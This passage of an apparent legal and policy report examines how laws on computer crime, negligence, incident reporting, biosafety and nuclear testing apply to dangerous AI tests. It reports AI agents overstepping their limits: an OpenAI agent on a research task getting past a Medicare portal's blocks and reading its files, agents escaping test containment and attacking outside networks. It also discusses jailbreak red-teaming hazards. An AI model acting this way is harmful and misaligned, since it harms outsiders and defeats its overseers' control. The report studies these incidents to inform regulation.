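New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, and it would probably treat the break-in the same way. The main practical difference is that developers in New York will have only 72 hours to report an incident, though the shorter deadline helps only if the incident is reportable. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would probably have covered more incidents, because it could include a model acting on its own in a way that showed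 an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not happened. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act works through the developer's own framework, so any duty to test, or rule on how to test, is indirect. Neither law requires an independent audit.

Illinois's SB 315 would also not require the developer to report the break-in if its definition of an incident depends on injury or catastrophic damage. An audit requirement could be more useful than incident reports in such a case, provided that the auditor may read the records of internal tests, because those records would show the break-in even if the developer did not have to report it.

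Congress may replace some of these state rules. According to Lau and colleagues, the draft Great American AI Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. FedScoop notes that states could still regulate models after deployment and apply their general laws. Testing before release is part of development, so states would probably have to wait to require that such tests be safely contained. The federal audits could address containment if auditors had to examine how companies run their tests. If they looked only at finished models and published frameworks, a developer could pass both audits in a year when its agents had broken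 into someone else's network during testing.

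## Legal responsibility when a test harms an outsider

If an AI agent enters an outside organisation's systems during a test, the organisation has to rely mostly on older, general laws on computer crime, negligence, privacy and contracts, which legislators and judges developed with people in mind. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and the authorities had to work out whether anyone had broken the law.

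### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one federal agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public interface without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. This happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Most reports give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in San Francisco.

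The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent, which "found a way around those blocks".

OpenAI said the breach happened during evaluation of an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet calls the work "an internet research task" in the *Terms of Reference* for its review of the incident. Some accounts also mention training, perhaps because OpenAI found the breach in a review that covered both training and evaluation. Either way, the agent's task was to look something up. Nobody had asked it to attack anything,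 even a practice target as in a cyber test, so precautions that apply only to cyber tests would not have covered this incident.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, at its public inbox for reports of security flaws. Agency staff saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. By then OpenAI had changed its practice and told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's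 *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

### Unauthorised access and intent

Computer-crime laws mostly punish people who meant to get into a computer without permission. The main access offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and obtains information by doing so.

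On facts like those in Australia, an American prosecutor could easily show that the agent had obtained information, and probably also that it had exceeded its authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The portal's published tables were open to everyone, but its program files were off limits.

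Intent is much harder to prove. OpenAI's staff meant the agent to visit websites, and the company says the intrusion was unintentional. The closest decided case is probably *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a self-copying program that spread faster than he expected and crashed computers across the early internet. The appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. Morris had designed his program to enter computers he had no right to use, whereas the developer of an escaped agent may have intended neither the access nor the damage.

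The American statute also punishes reckless damage, but only if the unauthorised access that caused it was intentional. A developer that foresaw that a system might escape and ran the test anyway could therefore be reckless in the everyday sense without having committed that offence.

In Britain, a person commits an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 if they make a computer perform a function, intending to gain access to a program or data, and know at the time that the access is unauthorised. They don't need to have a particular computer in mind. Someone who sends an agent to break into whatever it can find can therefore be convicted even if they had never heard of the victim.

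The knowledge requirement protects most evaluators. In the AI Security Institute's July test, staff told the agents to attack a practice network that they were entitled to attack. Staff accepted some risk by allowing open internet access, but suspecting that an agent might enter another computer without permission is different from knowing that it is doing so. Even section 3 of the Act, which covers recklessly impairing a computer, requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

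Australia's Criminal Code has a similar offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires intention and knowledge. The blocks Albanese described are good evidence that the data were restricted, but they don't show what anyone at OpenAI knew.

### Whose knowledge counts

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru wrote that she "would have thought someone would go to prison", according to The National (2026). To convict an individual, a prosecutor would have to find a person who had the state of mind that the crime requires.

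An agent's written reasoning sometimes suggests that it knew what it was doing, as when Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company. But an AI system is not a legal person, and courts don't automatically attribute its reasoning to its developer. When a human employee commits a crime on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit, American courts can treat the employee's intent as the company's. If a human research assistant had broken into the portal to finish an assignment, the employer might have been criminally liable. A court could try to extend this principle to AI agents, but it would first have to decide that software can have criminal intent.

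Staff knowledge counts only if they had it while the intrusion was happening. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August, after the access in June, so that knowledge can't supply the missing element. If staff saw an agent inside a stranger's system and let it continue, however, a prosecutor could argue that they had adopted the intrusion as their own.

This gives companies an incentive not to monitor their tests, since monitoring makes them more likely to acquire guilty knowledge. American law limits the advantage of not looking. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Simply failing to switch on a monitor would probably not meet that standard, though.

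Knowledge may also be divided among a company's employees. At OpenAI, one team noticed agents using forbidden internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July emergency didn't know about it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew. Doing so here might show that OpenAI knew its agents were getting online, but not that it intended them to enter a particular outsider's computer.

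Australia's Criminal Code gives prosecutors another way to prove that a company was at fault. They can show that it expressly, tacitly or impliedly permitted an offence, including by proving that its corporate culture tolerated or led to such offences. A laboratory that routinely ignored its alarms might be vulnerable to that argument.

All of these court decisions concerned people or ordinary companies. Applying them to an agent's intrusion is legal argument, not settled law.

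### Permission and good-faith research

A developer can let an evaluator attack its own model, software and network, but it can't give permission to enter someone else's. Under the Computer Misuse Act, consent has to come from someone entitled to control access to the computer. Anthropic's arrangement with Irregular therefore gave Claude no right to enter the three organisations' systems, even though both companies thought the test was contained. Their mistake is relevant only to the question of what their staff knew and intended. Providing an inbox for reporting security flaws also doesn't by itself give anyone permission to exploit them.

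Security researchers have long complained that computer-crime laws threaten useful work. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as work done solely to test or fix security flaws and designed to avoid harming anyone. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so an injured company can still sue and a state can still bring its own charges.

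Longpre and colleagues made a similar proposal for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They wanted developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in ways the terms of service forbid. Such a promise would help independent evaluators, but OpenAI or Anthropic can waive only its own claims, not those of Hugging Face or the Australian government.

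Such protections also assume a good-faith researcher who chooses a target, tries to limit the damage and reports what they find. When an agent attacks an outsider by accident, no person has chosen the target or decided how far to go. A law could protect evaluators from prosecution for such accidents if they had contained the test carefully and reported the accident quickly. But if it also barred civil claims, victims who never agreed to take part in the test would have to cover their own losses.

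### Negligence, data breaches and contracts

Most victims would probably do better to sue in negligence, which doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the tester owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

American courts sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

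*B* < *PL*

Suppose isolating a test would cost $20,000, and running it without isolation has a 1% chance of causing $5 million in damage. The expected loss is $50,000, so skipping isolation would be negligent.

Earlier warnings raise the probability of harm that a developer should have assumed. By the time OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, it knew that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure, so it would have trouble arguing that another escape was unforeseeable. The Medicare breach came before those events. A claimant could point to the forbidden internet access that a team noticed in May, but would have to connect it with the agent and the kind of task involved in the breach.

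Proving a loss that the law compensates may be harder than proving carelessness. Common-law courts often refuse to compensate financial loss when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and a court might treat those costs as property damage or as financial loss alone. The Australian government's direct losses were probably small. A developer could also argue that the victim's poor security contributed to the damage. This argument is relevant to the Medicare portal, an old system that the government now wants to retire.

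The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows some victims to sue, typically if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. But they must prove an offence under the Act, which expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software.

Data-breach laws mostly put duties on the organisation that holds the data. Under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation must notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. If the agent took no personal information, Services Australia probably didn't have to notify anyone. The Act's notification scheme also doesn't require an intruder to tell its victim. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to give notice, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. If an agent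 copied personal files, its developer might acquire privacy duties as the new holder of the data, especially in Europe, depending on the facts.

A contract between a developer and an evaluator can settle which of them pays. For example, it might require the evaluator to check that a test is offline, but cap the evaluator's liability to the developer at $1 million. If the evaluator fails to check and an outsider suffers $5 million of compensable damage, the cap doesn't reduce the outsider's claim, because the outsider never agreed to it. If the developer pays the outsider in full, it can recover only $1 million from the evaluator. A dispute over Irregular's environment would also depend on which company had agreed to close the internet connection.

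### The Australian investigations and a new offence

The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare breach and had not begun a criminal investigation. They saw no need for further action "at this stage". They didn't say that the access was lawful, so the legal question remains open. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese avoided a direct answer when reporters asked if OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

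On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its own rapid review. It has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The most important recommendation for a case like this one is to consider creating a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

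This would avoid the need to find an employee who knew about the intrusion. A court would instead look at the company's precautions, such as whether it had isolated the test and monitored the agent. The offence could therefore regulate how companies run tests, but they would need to know in advance what counts as reasonable. Otherwise, careful companies might drop useful tests while others took the risk. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an unsigned blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian, quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh as saying that the companies are too rich for fines to work. He wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, which would go further than an offence aimed at the company.

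The parliamentary committee concentrated on oversight. In October it advised Albanese to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report makes 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents. The law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) that none of them changes the law by itself.

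The committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain information in compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, which would make companies less afraid to report. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish a company on other evidence. But Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told it, so in a similar case a regulator might struggle to find enough independent evidence.

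## Tests of biological capability and the biosafety rules

Computer-crime and negligence law mostly apply after an agent has entered someone's systems, whereas biosafety rules require a laboratory to assess an experiment, and often get approval for it, before it begins. The rules almost never require anyone to run an experiment, but someone who chooses to grow a dangerous virus, for example, may face strict conditions. This makes them a natural model for regulating AI testing. They also apply directly to some AI tests, because one way to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is to observe what people can do in a laboratory with its help.

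### Written questions, expert red-teaming and uplift trials

The cheapest test of biological capability is a set of written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known sets, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, as tests of factual knowledge and short tasks. Frontier models now outperform experts on some such tests. The model only writes answers, so the hazard is in the test material. A question that separates experts from beginners has to ask about something beginners get wrong, and a full set of these questions with its answer key could guide someone through the difficult steps. Test designers can keep the questions private, but then other researchers can't easily check the results. Designers can also ask about related but harmless subjects, but this measures the danger less directly.

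In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Some of these tests run with safeguards off, to find out what information the model can provide, while others try to get past the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) mentions an OpenAI competition that offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

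Red-teaming can produce text that is more dangerous than what the model would produce by itself. A model's answer to an obscure laboratory question may mix correct and incorrect advice, and a beginner can't tell which is which. Once an expert has marked the errors, the transcript is a better guide than the original answer. A working jailbreak is also hazardous because anyone who learns it can use it on the released product. Cutting off the model's internet access during the session doesn't prevent either problem if the transcript is then stored in a shared folder.

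In some uplift trials, volunteers only write a plan, with or without a model's help, and experts grade it. A laboratory trial adds physical work, which brings the risk of infections, spills and badly handled waste. Participants in a successful one also learn laboratory skills. These may be ordinary skills that biology students learn every year, but a sponsor testing something closer to a real threat would have to consider whom it was teaching.

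### The randomised trial of 2025

Hong's team ran what it describes as the largest and longest trial of this kind between June and August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off.

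Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

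Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore too imprecise to show whether the models made a difference to people's chances of completing the core tasks.

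The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results hint at a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones too.

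To get a more sensitive estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, and it pools tasks as different as measuring out liquids and producing a virus. The result is probably best treated as a rough indication that mid-2025 models helped novices somewhat.

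The help was limited partly because participants struggled to get good answers. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The limited help is a legitimate result for a trial about novices, but a poor measure of the most a model could do.

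The trial is also a poor guide to current models. For most of it, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last few weeks. Developers have since released several newer generations, which are much better at working through long tasks and correcting their own mistakes. A model that detected a wrong DNA sequence would remove one of the main obstacles participants faced. The trial can't show how much difference that would make, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. But a real attempt would be harder in some respects, because the trial supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and never required participants to join the tasks into one project.

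Such trials are slow, which is a problem for any law that might require them. The laboratory work took eight weeks, nearly as long as the longest review that the American AI Security Act would allow, and the results appeared six months later. A developer can't realistically repeat this for every release, so it will have to rely mainly on written questions and red-teaming, with an occasional laboratory trial to check what the results of those tests mean in practice.

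### Risk groups, containment levels and prior approval

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, has published guidelines on genetic engineering for nearly 50 years. The guidelines cover experiments with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, roughly DNA and RNA that someone has joined together or made artificially.

A scientist starts by finding the microbe's risk group. Microbes in Risk Group 1 don't cause disease in healthy adults, while those in Risk Group 4 are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. The scientist then considers what they will do with the microbe in the experiment. For example, a laboratory may grow dengue viruses, which are in Risk Group 2, at the second containment level, but NIH recommends a higher level for infecting animals with them.

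Laboratory containment has four levels, known as biosafety levels. Level 1 resembles an ordinary teaching laboratory. Level 2 restricts access and uses safety cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets. At level 3, ventilation draws air inward to keep it from drifting out through the doors. At level 4, staff work in full-body suits or through sealed cabinets.

For many experiments, the institution's biosafety committee must approve both the risk assessment and the containment level before work starts. At least two of its members must come from outside the institution. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", which is a good reason not to leave it to the scientist who wants to do the experiment. Some experiments also need NIH approval. According to a summary from Middle Tennessee State University (2026), these include deliberately engineering genes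 for extremely potent toxins.

Under the guidelines, research begins when someone introduces the engineered molecule into a cell, organism or virus. The committee must approve the work before then, but a scientist can read, plan and consult an AI model without approval.

### Whom the rules bind

The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) explains that the guidelines are mandatory for every institution that receives NIH funding for research of this kind. Such an institution must also apply them to its privately funded projects or risk losing its NIH funds. A company without such funding does not have to follow them unless a contract or another law requires it to.

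The federal select-agent rules apply to anyone, public or private, who possesses, uses or transfers listed pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. Holders must register with the government, pass security checks and get prior approval for some restricted experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) says that, apart from these rules, federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research.

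Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger properties. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bans federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review any project that might meet this description before an agency can fund it. Scientists who find that their research may fall into the banned category must stop at once and tell their funder within 24 hours. OpenAI's staff had no comparable instruction when agents began attacking the company's own network in June.

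The July policy binds researchers and institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences, and the agencies that fund them. It only encourages other laboratories to adopt similar procedures, though it warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of future federal funding. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up some of the required reviews.

The European Union's contained-use directive of 2009 covers genetically modified microorganisms, including viruses and cells grown in culture. Member states implement the directive through national laws, which bind private companies as well as universities, regardless of who funds the work. A laboratory must assign each activity to one of four risk classes and notify the national authority before using a building for such work for the first time. Activities in the two highest classes need the authority's consent before they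 start. The laboratory must also report accidents immediately.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing the agency's guidelines with a policy that would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered organisms. The policy would also create a national centre to analyse laboratory accidents and near-misses. In June, NIH (2026) said it planned to publish the final policy in the autumn, to take effect six months later. The policy would still apply only to institutions with NIH funding, so a privately funded AI trial could remain outside it.

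### The rules applied to an uplift trial

Suppose a company repeated the 2025 trial today with newer models and the same harmless materials.

| Rule | Would it cover the laboratory work? | Would it cover the model's text? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Yes, if the institution receives NIH funding for this kind of research | No |
| Select-agent rules | No, because the trial uses no listed pathogen or toxin | No |
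| July 2026 gain-of-function policy | A federally funded institution would have to check the work, but a harmless virus should fall outside the ban | Not unless someone plans to make what the text describes, or a foreign entity of concern is involved |
| EU contained-use directive | Yes, through national law, if the trial takes place in the EU | No |

The only funders named for the original trial were private, so NIH's guidelines may not have applied to it directly. But Cambridge has had an ordinance on recombinant DNA since 1977, which requires laboratories in the city to get a permit and follow the guidelines. The ordinance probably covered the trial's DNA assembly. A similar trial in a town without such an ordinance might be subject to very little biosafety law.

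The researchers took many of the usual precautions. They trained participants in safety, used a level 2 laboratory and consulted a biosafety committee. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and the researchers designed the tasks so that materials from different tasks would not combine into something hazardous. An ethics board approved the protocol, though such boards are mainly concerned with the participants.

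None of these reviews necessarily covers what the model writes. The closest to a review of that text came from an advisory board that the researchers set up voluntarily. Its specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the study and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, one of them an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

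The gap is wider for tests with no laboratory work. The July policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if someone uses it to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent that came from such research. A developer could therefore hold a red-teaming session that produced an expert-corrected account of a dangerous procedure, and none of the four sets of rules in the table would require a committee to consider the risk first.

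Another American policy, published on 5 November, covers orders for synthetic DNA, the step at which text becomes physical material. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence. This screening could stop a dangerous order, but it can't retrieve a transcript that has already leaked. The main duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

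Export controls sometimes apply to text. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending a paper on bird flu to an American journal. He had done the experiments in a high-containment laboratory, and the dispute was about whether publishing the methods would help others repeat them. An evaluator who sends unpublished technical answers abroad might also need a licence. But export law depends on where information goes and who receives it, so it is a poor substitute for reviewing whether to produce the information at all.

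A better precaution would be to decide before a session who may read the transcripts, where to store them and when to delete them. The protection would match the hazard of the contents, as containment does for microbes, so expert corrections to a dangerous answer would need much more protection than a set of harmless questions.

### Anthropic's laboratory

On 18 September, Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that Anthropic's biology work had gone beyond computer evaluations. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, confirmed that it had a wet lab for physical experiments. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, which carried the same report, cited two unnamed people who said the lab was in the San Francisco Bay Area.

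The laboratory's purpose is less clear. Kauderer-Abrams compared Anthropic's approach with that of a typical biotechnology company, which does some work in its own facilities and some with partners. A spokesperson later said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery and declined to elaborate. This does not establish that Anthropic tests dangerous biological capabilities there.

One of the unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic wants its Claude models to direct robots through experiments with limited human intervention. In the 2025 trial, a person did the lab work with the model's advice and could ignore a bad instruction. An agent that controls a robot could act on its own mistake. If Anthropic or anyone else tested such an agent, a biosafety committee would need to review the planned experiment and also which materials and machines the agent could use. Anthropic's spokesperson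 said that human oversight remains essential for safety.

### Biosafety levels as a model for AI

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on biosafety levels, with stricter security and safeguards for more dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making a biological weapon.

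Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By contrast, a laboratory working under NIH's guidelines can't lower its containment level because a rival laboratory has done so.

The most useful practice AI testing could adopt from biosafety is review before exposure. A biosafety committee reviews the microbe, the procedure and the room together, and a change to any of them can require a new review. If a committee had been required to approve each new combination of model and access, the British AI Security Institute might have reconsidered open internet access before its July test.

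The comparison with biosafety is imperfect, because scientists usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before they work with it, while evaluators test a model because nobody knows what it can do. But biosafety specialists have some experience with unknown hazards. When an engineered organism combines genes from several sources, NIH suggests first considering the highest risk group among them and assuming that every gene will work as it did in its original host. For organisms with gene drives, which spread a genetic change quickly through a population, it suggests stricter containment until evidence supports lowering it. Under the NIH draft, a committee could not approve work with a novel organism that had no established containment level until NIH had set one.

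Evaluators could do something similar by assuming that a new model has at least the abilities of the strongest earlier one, and that extra tools will add to them. They would sometimes overestimate the danger and spend money on unnecessary isolation. They would still underestimate a model with an entirely new ability. Staged testing can reduce that risk, but the first stage has to be safe enough for a model whose abilities nobody has measured.

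### The leak at Pirbright

Formal containment has also failed in biology. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm in southern England, near a site at Pirbright shared by a government-funded research institute and the vaccine company Merial. Both worked with the virus under the strictest category of containment for animal diseases, and a government department licensed and inspected them.

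Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains leading to the site's final treatment plant, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated soil off the site. The laboratories' more visible defences did little once the waste had left the building. For several years, people at the site had discussed replacing the drains but had not done so. Responsibility for shared infrastructure was also a weakness in Irregular's tests for Anthropic.

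The outbreak spread to several more farms, but investigators traced it quickly because the virus matched a laboratory strain first isolated in the 1960s. Good records of which strains each laboratory holds make such tracing possible. Hugging Face had no such records to consult in July 2026 when it was working out whose model had attacked it. A register of high-risk tests, listing the model, the dates and the outgoing network addresses, might have shortened the search.

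The virus at Pirbright escaped through an existing gap, and it could not look for another way out after engineers repaired the drains. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found another way out after the repairs of early July. An inspector of AI tests therefore can't rely on checking that the known barriers are intact. Someone also has to attack the barriers with an agent at least as capable as the one they are meant to hold, and that attack is itself a dangerous-capability test that needs containment.

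## Rules that license the test itself: nuclear explosions, drug trials and self-driving cars

Biosafety committees review an experiment before it starts, and governments have taken a similar approach to some other dangerous tests. They went further with nuclear weapons and tried to ban testing, though several kept the weapons.

### Two treaties on nuclear explosions

A country can own a nuclear bomb without ever exploding one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which deals with possession, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and its other members promise not to acquire the weapons. Separate treaties deal with test explosions.

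The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963, after years of American, Soviet and British tests had spread radioactive fallout around the world. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Members may still test underground if the radioactive debris stays within their own borders, so for those tests the treaty is a containment rule. A similar rule for AI would let developers run whatever they liked inside their own networks but prohibit any effect on someone else's. About 125 countries have joined the treaty, though China and France never did. It provided for no inspectors, so governments have had to monitor one another with their own instruments.

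The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would end the exception for underground tests. Its first article, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bars members from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". They must also prevent nuclear explosions anywhere under their control and take no part in one elsewhere. The treaty doesn't define an explosion. The United States reads it as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, which allows computer simulations and experiments that compress plutonium without starting one.

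The treaty has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for it to take effect, but it is still not in force. All 44 named countries with nuclear technology must ratify it first, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023. Late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis", according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first. At the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that a new test could provoke others, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon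 states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

Even so, countries have tested on only 10 occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. North Korea is the only country to have tested this century. How much the treaty contributed to this decline is unclear, because the largest nuclear powers already had data from hundreds of explosions and could rely increasingly on simulation.

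The ban is easier to police than most because an explosion is hard to hide. The CTBTO's network will have 337 facilities, more than 90% of which already work. They detect shockwaves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. The network detected all of North Korea's declared tests. Signatories receive the time, place and size of a suspected explosion within hours. The main gap in verification is that members can't request an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

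An AI test leaves no comparable trace. From outside, a data centre where agents are attacking a practice network looks much like one where they are writing code. To enforce a ban or a permit requirement, a government would have to rely on records, inspections and whistleblowers. It might also need a large budget. The CTBTO has nearly 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year, 13 times the annual budget of the American government's AI testing centre, on a treaty that is not yet in force.

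### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Laboratory work on bomb cores was dangerous too, and the scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico at first did some of it by hand. On the night of 21 August 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core, with only a security guard in the room. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the core, so each one brought it closer to a self-sustaining chain reaction. He dropped one onto the stack, which started the reaction, and pulled it away. The radiation killed him 25 days later.

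The laboratory reviewed its procedures and called for at least two people at such experiments and for instruments with audible alarms. It also began discussing remote-controlled equipment. But staff were still working by hand on 21 May 1946, when Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment with the same core. He was lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over it, using a screwdriver to keep a gap open. The screwdriver slipped, exposing Slotin and the seven other people in the room to radiation. Slotin died nine days later.

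After Daghlian's death, people at Los Alamos had still worked close to the core, under rules that required more care. After Slotin's, the laboratory ended hands-on work of this kind and moved the experiments to machines that its scientists operated from about a quarter of a mile away. OpenAI followed a similar sequence in 2026. In early July it repaired the package service that its agents had broken into and kept using it, and it moved training to an offline copy of the web only in the autumn. But distance protects people from radiation much better than from software, because moving an operator away from an agent makes the operator no safer if the agent is still connected to the internet.

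### Tests that only officials can mark

One part of American nuclear law already affects AI tests directly. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Most secret information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data can be what lawyers call "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it is created, even if a private person worked it out independently.

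Courts have rarely examined how far this idea extends. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together from unclassified material. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

A language model could do much the same as that writer. If an engineer without a security clearance asks a model about bomb design and gets a correct answer, the transcript might contain Restricted Data. The engineer couldn't check, because checking would require documents the engineer isn't allowed to read. No court has decided whether a model's output can be born secret, but a careful lawyer would probably advise a company to assume that it can. For the same reason, a company can't write its own answer key. A serious test needs cleared specialists and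 secure computers, and the Department of Energy controls access to both.

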